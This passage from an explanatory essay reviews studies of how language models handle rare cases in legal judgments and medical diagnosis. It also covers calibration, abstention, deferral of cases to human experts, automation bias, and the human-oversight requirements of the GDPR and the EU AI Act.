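Tu and colleagues tested seven models on 128 of the cases.

| Model | Closest to the court | Too rigid | Ungrounded | Exact sentence |
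|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 74.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8% | 7.8% | 2.3% | 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open) | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open) | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% | 18.0% |

The researchers conclude that the direction of failure changes with scale, because open models mostly err towards ungrounded decisions and commercial ones towards the statute's default outcome. This is true of the errors taken together, since about three-quarters of the commercial models' errors were rigid, compared with a third of the open models'. However, stronger models made fewer errors of both kinds. GPT-5.6 was too rigid in seven cases, compared with 26 for Gemma. Ungrounded errors fell faster than rigid ones,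 so most of the stronger models' remaining errors were rigid.

If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes about exceptions, and most of the remaining mistakes will be refusals to make an exception. The evidence for a trend over time is indirect, though, because all seven models are recent and differ mainly in size and developer. Some of the gap may come from differences in the evidence the models received. Models that could not process sound got a written description of the recordings. Using text alone lowered the average score of the researchers' own system by 24 percentage points in a separate test.

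Results from that system, JusticeAgent, suggest that a good procedure can make up for a weaker model. A separate agent looks for evidence on each element of the offence, such as how serious the injury was. Another agent then applies the law, using notes on how courts have treated similar circumstances. With this procedure, Qwen matched the court in 85.2% of cases, about as often as Claude Sonnet 5 did without it. Qwen's ungrounded decisions fell from 30.5% to 5.5%, and its rigid ones from 14.8% to 9.4%.

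Removing the notes on circumstances added two rigid errors and two ungrounded ones. These figures do not support Tu and colleagues' claim that the system drifts towards the statutory default without the notes, so it is still unclear what would make a model less rigid.

GPT-5.6 gave the court's exact sentence in 85% of cases. This is surprisingly high, because judges often disagree with one another, as the magistrates in Harris County did over a simpler choice. The precedents supplied with each case may have helped. The model may also have memorised some cases, since those with public footage are often well known. The researchers changed the names and blocked web searches, but a model could still recognise a famous case from its facts.

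The test has no scores for human judges working from the same material. The researchers also did not choose the cases for being unusual, so even a 94% match with the courts does not show how GPT-5.6 would do on the few cases that most needed an exception.

### A rule's wording and its purpose

A model may make rigid decisions because it attends to the wording of a rule and overlooks its purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested for this in five experiments with 13 models. In one vignette, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent noisy interruptions by unruly pets, and four people then come in.

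| Visitor | Breaks the wording | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A man with an unruly dog | Yes | Yes |
| A blind man with a trained guide dog | Yes | No |
| A man with a naughty monkey | No | Yes |
| A man having dinner with colleagues | No | No |

In the first experiment, 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, rated how far they agreed that each visitor had broken the rule. The rule's wording and purpose both affected the ratings that people and all four models gave.

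The models might have been repeating published results, so the researchers also wrote new vignettes after the models' training had ended. They expected the new vignettes to work like the old ones. Instead, people gave the wording slightly less weight in the new vignettes, and so did all four models. Memory of published results can't easily explain why the models shared this unexpected shift.

A second experiment used newer but smaller models, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their ratings typically correlated with people's at about 0.9, even when the researchers varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale. Wording influenced these models roughly twice as much as purpose did. In the last experiment, both also influenced GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and three other models. Longer reasoning usually made little difference, although it somewhat reduced the influence of wording on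 Claude Sonnet 5.

Current models can therefore recognise that a guide dog is a special case under a no-dogs rule, so their rigid decisions are less likely to come from not understanding what rules are for. But the vignettes state each rule's purpose, while lawyers often disagree about the purpose of a statute.

The experiments also used ordinary people's opinions about whether someone had broken a rule as the standard, and did not test whether the rule should be enforced. A judge might agree that the blind man broke the rule but still refuse to penalise him, or hold that disability law overrides the restaurant's sign.

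Nunes and colleagues also found that repeated answers from one model varied less than answers from different people. Courts usually welcome consistency, but if they all used the same model on a question that divides people, every litigant would tend to get the answer held by the same group.

### When the usual outcome is a good guess

A model can also get unusual cases wrong by predicting whatever courts usually decide. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on recent cases from the European Court of Human Rights and found signs of this. All the cases concerned Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression but lets states restrict it for certain reasons.

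The Court asks up to four questions in such a case. Did the state interfere with someone's expression? Did the interference have a basis in law? Did it pursue a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime? Was it necessary in a democratic society? The last question is a standard rather than a rule, and gives the judges the most discretion.

The Court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases evaluated (77%), so answering "violation" every time would have been correct in 17 cases. GPT-5.4 predicted 18 outcomes correctly with only basic instructions, 17 with an expert's account of the four steps, and 17 with steps it worked out itself from the Court's official guide.

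A score of 17 does not prove that the model always gave the common answer, since it could have made a few mistakes in each direction. But Raina and colleagues list a bias towards predicting a violation among its recurring errors. The expert's instructions, as printed, get the last step backwards and call for a "violation" when the restriction was necessary. GPT-5.4 can't have followed that step literally very often, or its accuracy would have been much lower.

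Tergek v. Türkiye shows what the model could miss. A prison withheld internet printouts that a prisoner's sister and wife had sent him. He said they contained exercises for an injured ankle and material for a course in real-estate management. The Court accepted that the restriction was proportionate, even though the prisoner's case looks strong on these facts alone. It reasoned that people could hide messages in large numbers of printed pages and that staff could not reasonably check them all. Published books do not pose the same problem. GPT-5.4's analysis did not account for this practical difference, and it gave weight to a Turkish judge's finding in the prisoner's favour that Türkiye's Constitutional Court had not followed.

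The Court also had information that the model lacked. For example, the parties agreed in their submissions that the prison's action had a basis in Turkish law, but the facts given to GPT-5.4 did not include this.

The habit of always predicting the usual outcome is hard to spot because the predictions are often right. Suppose a court finds a violation in 80 of 100 cases. A model that always predicts a violation is right 80% of the time. Another model considers each case and is right 75% of the time, both when the court finds a violation and when it doesn't.

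| | 80 cases with a violation | 20 cases without | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts a violation | 80 right | 0 right | 80% |
| Considers each case | 60 right | 15 right | 75% |

The first model has the higher overall accuracy but gets every minority case wrong. If accuracy is calculated separately for each outcome and then averaged, the second model ranks higher, with 75% to the first model's 50%.

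The first strategy is reasonable for a forecaster, because someone who can't tell which cases are different will be right most often by predicting the common outcome. A judge who worked that way would be deciding cases without considering them. At the human-rights court, states with a good reason for a restriction would lose, and at a tribunal that rejects 80% of asylum appeals, so would every refugee whose appeal should succeed.

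A case with a minority outcome is not always a rare case in the sense used here. Some of the five cases without a violation may have been ordinary. With only five such cases, the study is useful as a warning about how to score legal predictions, but it is weak evidence of how often GPT-5.4 gets unusual cases wrong.

### Uncommon kinds of dispute

*ASP2LJ* (2025) compares how models perform on ordinary and rare legal cases. Its researchers counted how often each type of dispute appeared in Chinese court records from 2018 to 2021. One year's records contained 809,843 disputes over legal inheritance and only one over a cargo-handling contract. The researchers then collected 120 later cases of the least common types, 90 civil and 30 criminal, and compared models' results on them with results on an existing set of 420 cases.

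The table shows results for GPT-4, one of the strongest models in the study. Newer models have long since replaced it. The ordinary cases are those at first instance, meaning before any appeal.

| GPT-4 | Ordinary cases | Rare cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct criminal charge | 88.1% | 83.5% |
| Correct prison term | 53.1% | 43.9% |
| Correct fine | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Score for civil and administrative outcomes | 47.6% | 18.6% |
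| Analysis marked correct by law students | 83.5% | 42.6% |

The score for civil and administrative outcomes falls when a model misses something the court ordered or adds something the court did not order. The other models also did worse on the rare cases.

Rarity may not be the whole explanation. The rare cases involved an average of 6.9 articles of law, compared with 3.7 for the ordinary ones, so they were probably more complicated. A fairer comparison would match rare and ordinary cases that involve a similar number of articles. The differences in charges and prison terms could also be due to chance, because there were only 30 rare criminal cases.

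These cases are closer to rare facts than to exceptions. A dispute over cargo handling may almost never reach the courts and still have a clear answer in contract law. As with rare diseases, looking things up should help, and here it apparently did. The researchers built a system around a small model, Qwen1.5-7B. The system searches for statutes and earlier cases and has simulated lawyers argue both sides. On rare civil cases it scored 16.7%, compared with 9.0% for the model alone and 18.6% for GPT-4. Without the search step, its score fell to 12.5%.

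### A failed exam and a win over law professors

Two studies of legal writing seem to contradict each other. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), three models sat the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, and none passed the written part. In the Stanford-led *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen American law professors made 2,918 blind comparisons of answers to students' questions. When one answer came from a model and the other from a colleague, the professors preferred the model's about 75% of the time.

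| | Karp and colleagues | Salinas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A full written judgment in one dispute | Answers of about 90 words to 40 questions on contract law |
| Models | GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, alone and in Google's NotebookLM |
| Graders | Examiners who knew that AI had written the texts | Professors who did not know who had written each answer |
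| Standard | At least 50 marks out of 100 and no fundamental errors | Better than a colleague's quick answer |

The Polish exam was much harder. A candidate has to turn a case file into a judgment, with the right panel, parties, legal provisions, reasoning and costs, and one fundamental error is enough to fail. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and Bielik 8. All three got no marks for their use of legal provisions. Claude cited articles that do not exist, and GPT-4.1 raised a legal problem that was not in the case. Search contributed to the errors by sometimes retrieving similarly worded provisions from the wrong statute.

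The same models were good at routine checks. On 101 real cases, GPT-4.1 was about 98% accurate at extracting details such as dates and fees and at checking formal requirements.

The professors, by contrast, answered questions of the kind a first-year student might ask after class. One question was whether somebody who has promised $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race can withdraw the offer when the swimmers are halfway. The professors were told to spend no more than about three minutes on each answer and to avoid research. With more time and research, a professor might well have beaten the model. But differences in length and style explained only part of the preference for the models' answers, and the professors flagged 3.5% of those answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers.

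The choice of models probably matters too, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, unlike GPT-4.1, reasons at length before it answers. American contract law also makes up far more of the models' training data than Polish procurement law. All these models are now old. Salinas and colleagues later used an AI judge to rank newer ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first.

The grading also differed. The Polish examiners knew that a machine had written the judgments, which may have made them stricter, though they maintained that this made no difference because the texts were so much worse than human ones. They marked against set criteria, while the professors picked the better of two answers. A model can win every such comparison without producing anything good enough for a court. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that researchers rarely justify their choice between these two methods.

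Using an AI judge to mark legal work is risky, as the Polish study also found. When Karp and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the three failed judgments, it gave them between 85 and 90 marks. It gave Bielik's judgment 85, while the examiners had given it 8. Salinas and colleagues had better reason to trust their AI judge, because they first checked that it agreed with the majority of professors about as often as the most typical professor did. That check covered short answers on contract law and does not apply to full judgments.

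### Explaining the law and deciding a case

A model that explains the law well, as in the professors' study, may not apply it well. The most direct evidence for this comes from the human-rights study, in which three senior law students rated how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had dealt with each of the four steps. Its analyses averaged 4.27 out of 5 when it predicted the outcome correctly and 4.20 when it did not, so the ratings were almost no guide to whether a prediction was right. This finding is limited because nearly all the ratings were high, which leaves little room for a correlation, and because a model may disagree with the Court for defensible reasons.

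The Polish examiners similarly found that GPT-4.1's judgment looked professional at first glance and that its faults became clear only on careful reading. Claude's judgment reached a largely correct result, but they considered its reasoning badly flawed. A losing party needs sound reasons as well as the right result, because without them it is hard to know whether to appeal.

Explaining the law and deciding a case differ more when the case is unusual. A student's question, like a trivia question, already identifies the issue. In court, someone has to notice that a routine-looking case raises an unusual issue, as with the printouts in Tergek, and decide which side's account to believe.

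The professors' study also contains few unusual cases. Salinas and colleagues asked for questions that avoided niche topics. The professors who wrote the 40 questions labelled seven as depending on a vague standard and three as having no clear rule or precedent. The models did about as well on these ten as on the rest, which is encouraging. But eight of the ten ask for an explanation, such as why the law lets people set damages in advance, and only two describe a situation and ask how the law would treat it.

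In one of those two, an aunt promises to pay her nephew a monthly sum equal to his wages if he gives up his part-time job to study. The question is whether this is a binding contract or just a promise of a gift. Salinas and colleagues note that opposing legal answers can both be high quality. A professor could therefore prefer a model's answer for its careful reasoning, whichever side it took. If the nephew sued, a judge would have to decide whether the aunt must pay, and the professors' preferences do not show how well a model would make that decision.

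## Passing the rare cases to a person

If a model is reliable on routine cases but not on rare ones, an office could let it decide the routine cases and pass the others to a person. This is called deferral. In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out how a program should weigh the errors it avoids against the cases it declines to decide. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) describes a newer example of deferral, in which a model reads the mammograms it is confident about and radiologists read the rest.

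Passing cases to a person reduces errors only if the model identifies the cases it should not decide, those cases reach someone with time for them, and that person decides them better than the model would.

### How many errors a flag prevents

The hypothetical model in the first section made 39 errors in 1,000 cases, 20 of them in the 50 rare cases. Suppose a flag sends 80% of the rare cases and 10% of the routine ones to a person. That person receives 40 rare cases and 95 routine ones, or 135 in total. The model makes about four errors in the 10 rare cases it keeps and about 17 in the 855 routine ones, so its errors fall from 39 to about 21.

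The person will make some errors too. The expert in the same example got 90% of rare cases and 96% of routine ones right, so she would make about eight errors in the 135 cases.

| | Model's errors | Expert's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 39 | – | 39 |
| Expert decides everything | – | 43 | 43 |
| Expert gets 135 cases at random | 33.7 | 5.8 | 39.5 |
| Expert gets the 135 flagged cases | 21.1 | 7.8 | 28.9 |

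With this flag, the model and the expert together do better than either alone. Sending the expert 135 random cases instead achieves nothing, because they contain only about five of the model's errors. The benefit depends on how well the flag separates rare cases from routine ones.

The expert would also have to get at least 65% of the flagged rare cases right for the office to make fewer errors than the model alone.

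Most of the 21 remaining errors are in routine cases, which a flag for rarity is not meant to catch. A flag for likely errors would be more useful, and the obvious thing to base it on is the model's own confidence.

### Confidence as a flag

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Good calibration is not enough to decide which cases to pass to a person. If the model in the example gave a confidence of 96% for every case, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, but that number would not help anyone find the rare cases, where the model is right only 60% of the time. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which uneven calibration made abstaining harmful for under-represented conditions, even though the overall calibration error looked small.

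Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, says he has seen something similar in medical models. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), he describes models assigning the same confidence score to a recommendation for an unfamiliar kind of patient as to one for a textbook case. He said this in an interview, and the article gives no figures. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) provides some published support. It tested five models on cases with missing clinical information and found that they often failed to lower their confidence. The proprietary models were better calibrated than the open ones and declined to answer more often, but still made many confident errors.

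Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested confidence on rare cases directly. They used 2,000 records from the PhenoPacket Store, including 939 patients with ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000. Eight small open models put the right disease first for at most 4.6% of these patients. That alone limits what a flag can do:

accuracy on the cases answered ≤ p/c (and never more than 1)

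Suppose a model is right about 46 of 1,000 patients and answers only the 100 cases it is most confident about. Even if those 100 include all 46, it will be wrong about the other 54. A better measure of confidence could not reduce that number, because the model has no other right answers to include.

The stronger DeepSeek-V4 models got 16% to 22% of the ultra-rare cases right. When they answered only the 10% of cases they were most confident about, they met the researchers' target of at least 50% accuracy. So confidence can help identify which cases to pass to a person, even for very rare diseases, provided the model has learned enough about them. Even poorly calibrated confidence can be useful. One of the small models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, was much too confident overall but could still give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones about 90% of the time.

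A flag can also pick out the wrong patients. The same study tried a program that compares a patient's symptoms with disease profiles. Its confidence was too low for it to endorse its diagnosis for any of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded symptoms. Yet its diagnosis was correct for 19.4% of them, not far below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven symptoms. Flagging low confidence would have sent all 217 to a doctor, mainly because so few of their symptoms were recorded.

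It is also hard to check that a flag works on rare cases, because there are so few of them. The researchers estimate that certifying 80% accuracy on the most confident tenth would take about 26,600 ultra-rare cases.

Disagreement between several models could also flag a case for a person, but models can make the same mistake. *ClinEdge* (2026) used 32 real cases that clinicians picked because each contained something likely to defeat pattern matching. The best of seven systems passed eight. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option, so an office that referred cases to a person only when models disagreed would have missed many of these errors.

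### Declining to answer or asking for more

A model can decline to answer instead of reporting a confidence score, but in 2025 models were poor at this. *AbstentionBench* (2025) combined 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable, and found that larger models were no better at abstaining. Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, although it improved their answers to other questions.

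The problem persisted into 2026. Leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information, according to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026). Models sometimes detected that information was missing but answered anyway. Developers can probably reduce this weakness, since *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a change in training helped.

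Medical questions give similar results, at least for older models. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to remove key details from exam questions, then added an option to abstain. Even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain, and larger models did little better. For most models, offering the option to abstain raised uncertainty much more than removing the details did.

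Abstaining also doesn't distinguish cases that one more fact would settle from cases that a clinician has to take over. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) therefore lets models choose between giving a diagnosis, asking for one more fact and deferring. Yang and Wu tested GPT-5.6 Terra (with reasoning turned off), Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B on 50 invented patients, revealing a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of each patient's information.

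In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two of the models chose different actions. Even when they had all the information, Qwen asked for more information on half of the patients, while Gemini diagnosed 92%. An office's workload could therefore depend heavily on which model it bought.

The researchers also compared Qwen's choices with what it did when it could only diagnose or abstain.

| Qwen's response in 200 situations | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
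|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The extra options mainly led Qwen to give fewer right answers. It avoided 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses but made 12 new ones in other cases. It was also not very good at choosing questions. It gave the right diagnosis 43.8% of the time after receiving the fact it had asked for, compared with 38.1% after receiving a random fact, a difference that could be due to chance. Only Qwen took these two tests, so the stronger models may do better.

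Lange and his colleagues have tried to use prompts to make models more cautious. With new prompts, GPT-4.1 mini sought more context in 97.3% of difficult health conversations, up from 7.8%, according to preliminary results in Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*. Because the developers think a model should nearly always ask in these conversations, the result shows that a prompt can make a model ask questions, but not that the model can tell when a question is necessary. *CLEAR* (2026), however, tried several sets of instructions in preliminary tests and concluded that rewording would not easily fix models' lack of humility.

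Any flag that relies on the file will miss some rare cases. A model may be less confident about an obscure disease because the details are unfamiliar, but it can treat a broken-leg case as routine if it overlooks the decisive fact. The file of a tenant whose partner secretly controls her bank account may contain nothing unusual. When the file is missing facts, it is more useful to know where people tend to have information that the model lacks.

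### Finding the cases where people know more

Rohan Alur, Manish Raghavan and Devavrat Shah developed a method for this. The ExpertTest used at Georgia State asks whether experts add information at all. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, try to find the groups of cases in which they do. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the algorithms that an office could realistically use.
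2. Sort the cases into groups within which none of these algorithms can tell who will have which outcome.
3. Within each group, test whether the experts' judgements still predict the outcome.
4. Use the experts' judgements in the groups where they do.

Formally, a group S is "indistinguishable" if, for every algorithm f in the chosen set,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

where X is the recorded data, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. Covariance (Cov) measures whether two things rise and fall together. Within the group, then, the algorithms' predictions have almost no relation to what happens.

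Suppose such a group contains 100 patients, 50 of whom are seriously ill. An algorithm can do no better than give each a 50% risk, which produces an average squared error of 0.25. A doctor picks out 40 of the 50 ill patients and wrongly picks 10 of the others. The patients she picks therefore have an 80% risk, and the rest have 20%. Using those figures lowers the error to 0.16. The researchers prove that the reduction in error is always at least four times the square of the covariance between the doctor's judgement and the outcome, apart from a small allowance for α. Here the covariance is 0.15, and four times its square is 0.09, which equals the reduction in this example.

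They applied the method to 500 chest X-rays, eight algorithms and three radiologists. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But the algorithms all answered "collapsed" for one group of 148 patients. The published rates imply the following numbers for that group.

| | Collapsed lungs identified (of 106) | Other patients cleared (of 42) | Total right |
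|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

The radiologists could tell some of these patients apart, which no algorithm did, and they outperformed all eight algorithms on the researchers' chosen measure. But on plain accuracy, two of the radiologists were ahead by one patient and the third was well behind. Sending these patients to a radiologist makes sense if avoiding false alarms is worth missing some collapsed lungs. Five other radiologists decided the correct answers by majority vote, which may have favoured the human readers.

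The emergency-room study by Alur and colleagues applied the method to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the gut. It sorted them into seven groups that no decision tree up to three questions deep could divide further. Within some of these groups, doctors' decisions about whom to admit still predicted who would come to harm, but adding those decisions to the predictions did not significantly reduce the overall error.

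The groups were more useful for deciding when to defer. For each group, a hospital could admit everybody, send everybody home or leave the decision to the doctor.

| | Decisions automated | Admitted, of patients who came to harm | Admitted, of other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor decides everything | 0% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Doctor decides in six groups | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Doctor decides in one group | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

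Leaving only one group of patients to doctors would avoid many unnecessary admissions. But this rule would send home about 26 of every 1,000 patients who came to harm, compared with three when doctors decided every case. Clinical guidelines require such rules to catch at least 99% of these patients, so a hospital could not safely adopt this one.

The method needs enough patients in each group to test the doctors' judgement, so it cannot identify a one-off case that needs a person. It also depends on the algorithms chosen. A language model that read the doctors' notes might divide some groups that a small decision tree could not.

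### How people respond to a model's advice

Simulations of deferral usually assume that a person decides a deferred case as she would without the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025). Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute breathing failure and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, any of which a patient might have.

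The clinicians had no AI for the first three patients. For the other six, half of the clinicians saw all the predictions of a conventional AI model. The other half saw the same predictions, except that the system replaced the wrong ones with a message that the model "defers to you". The system also withheld a few correct predictions to make the test more realistic. The table covers the conditions for which it withheld, or would have withheld, a prediction.

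| | No AI | Saw the AI's prediction | Told that the AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Clinicians often followed the wrong predictions, a tendency known as automation bias. Deferral stopped them giving extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed more needed ones than they had without AI. This is possibly because, when the model made no prediction about a condition, they took that as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it was not. Among the 78 clinicians who had used such tools before, the rate of missed treatments rose by only two percentage points, compared with 13 among the others. This suggests that experience may help, although the experienced group also contained more physicians and older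 people.

The clinicians could still see the model's predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have drawn their attention away from the condition it had left out. An office that passes on a whole case without any advice might avoid this problem. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier wildlife conservation experiment in which the AI's advice was either fully visible or fully hidden, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

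Many offices would instead have a person check every decision that the model drafts, which does catch some errors. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had 18 clinicians label medical terms in patients' notes. When the software suggested a list of labels, the clinicians usually noticed if none was suitable and searched for a better one. When it filled in some of the labels beforehand, they corrected wrong labels but added fewer of their own for terms it had missed, though they believed they were being thorough. A reviewer may similarly correct what is in a drafted decision without noticing that it leaves out a possible exception.

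Reviewers also have reasons to agree with a model even when they doubt it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who thinks a lump in the thyroid is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool has marked it as suspicious. If she follows the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document and justify her decision, and the patient may suffer if the tool was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that a clinician's review is therefore not a reliable safeguard and shifts responsibility from developers to doctors.

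Even a conscientious reviewer may make the result worse. Managed Healthcare Executive describes a trial of 58 physicians in Pakistan in which those with a language model scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning and those without one scored 42.6%. But the model alone did better than the physicians using it, except in about a third of cases. Human review would be valuable if an office could identify those cases beforehand.

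### Time and practice

Deferred cases are likely to take longer than average. Suppose an office spends 20 minutes on each of 1,000 cases, and a model then takes over all but the 135 flagged ones. If the office cuts its staff in proportion, the remaining staff will still have 20 minutes per case, although the rare ones may need an hour. They could be as hurried as the officials Lipsky described, but with only hard cases to handle. Georgia State instead halved its advisers' caseloads to about 150 students.

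People may also lose skills they no longer practise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators who step in only when a machine fails get little practice at the job, yet face its hardest moments.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* found signs of this among experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that points out growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall. It also concerned doctors who used AI on ordinary cases, not people who saw only hard ones.

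Someone who sees only flagged cases may also forget what an ordinary case looks like and start to treat too many cases as exceptions. An office could reduce this risk by sending her a random sample of routine cases as well, to decide without seeing the model's answer. These would keep her in practice, and comparing her decisions with the model's would reveal some of the errors that the flag misses.

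### What EU law requires

European law requires human involvement in some decisions, whether or not the case is rare. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

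Under deferral, this right matters most in the routine cases, because nobody reviews them. A token signature does not solve the problem, because European data-protection authorities say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

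The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used in college admissions, public benefits and emergency triage, or to help judges. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and overrule or stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act does not generally require a person to decide each case.

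As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as public benefits, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The date for a particular system therefore depends on that amendment. Neither law requires an office to show that its reviewers make better decisions than the model.
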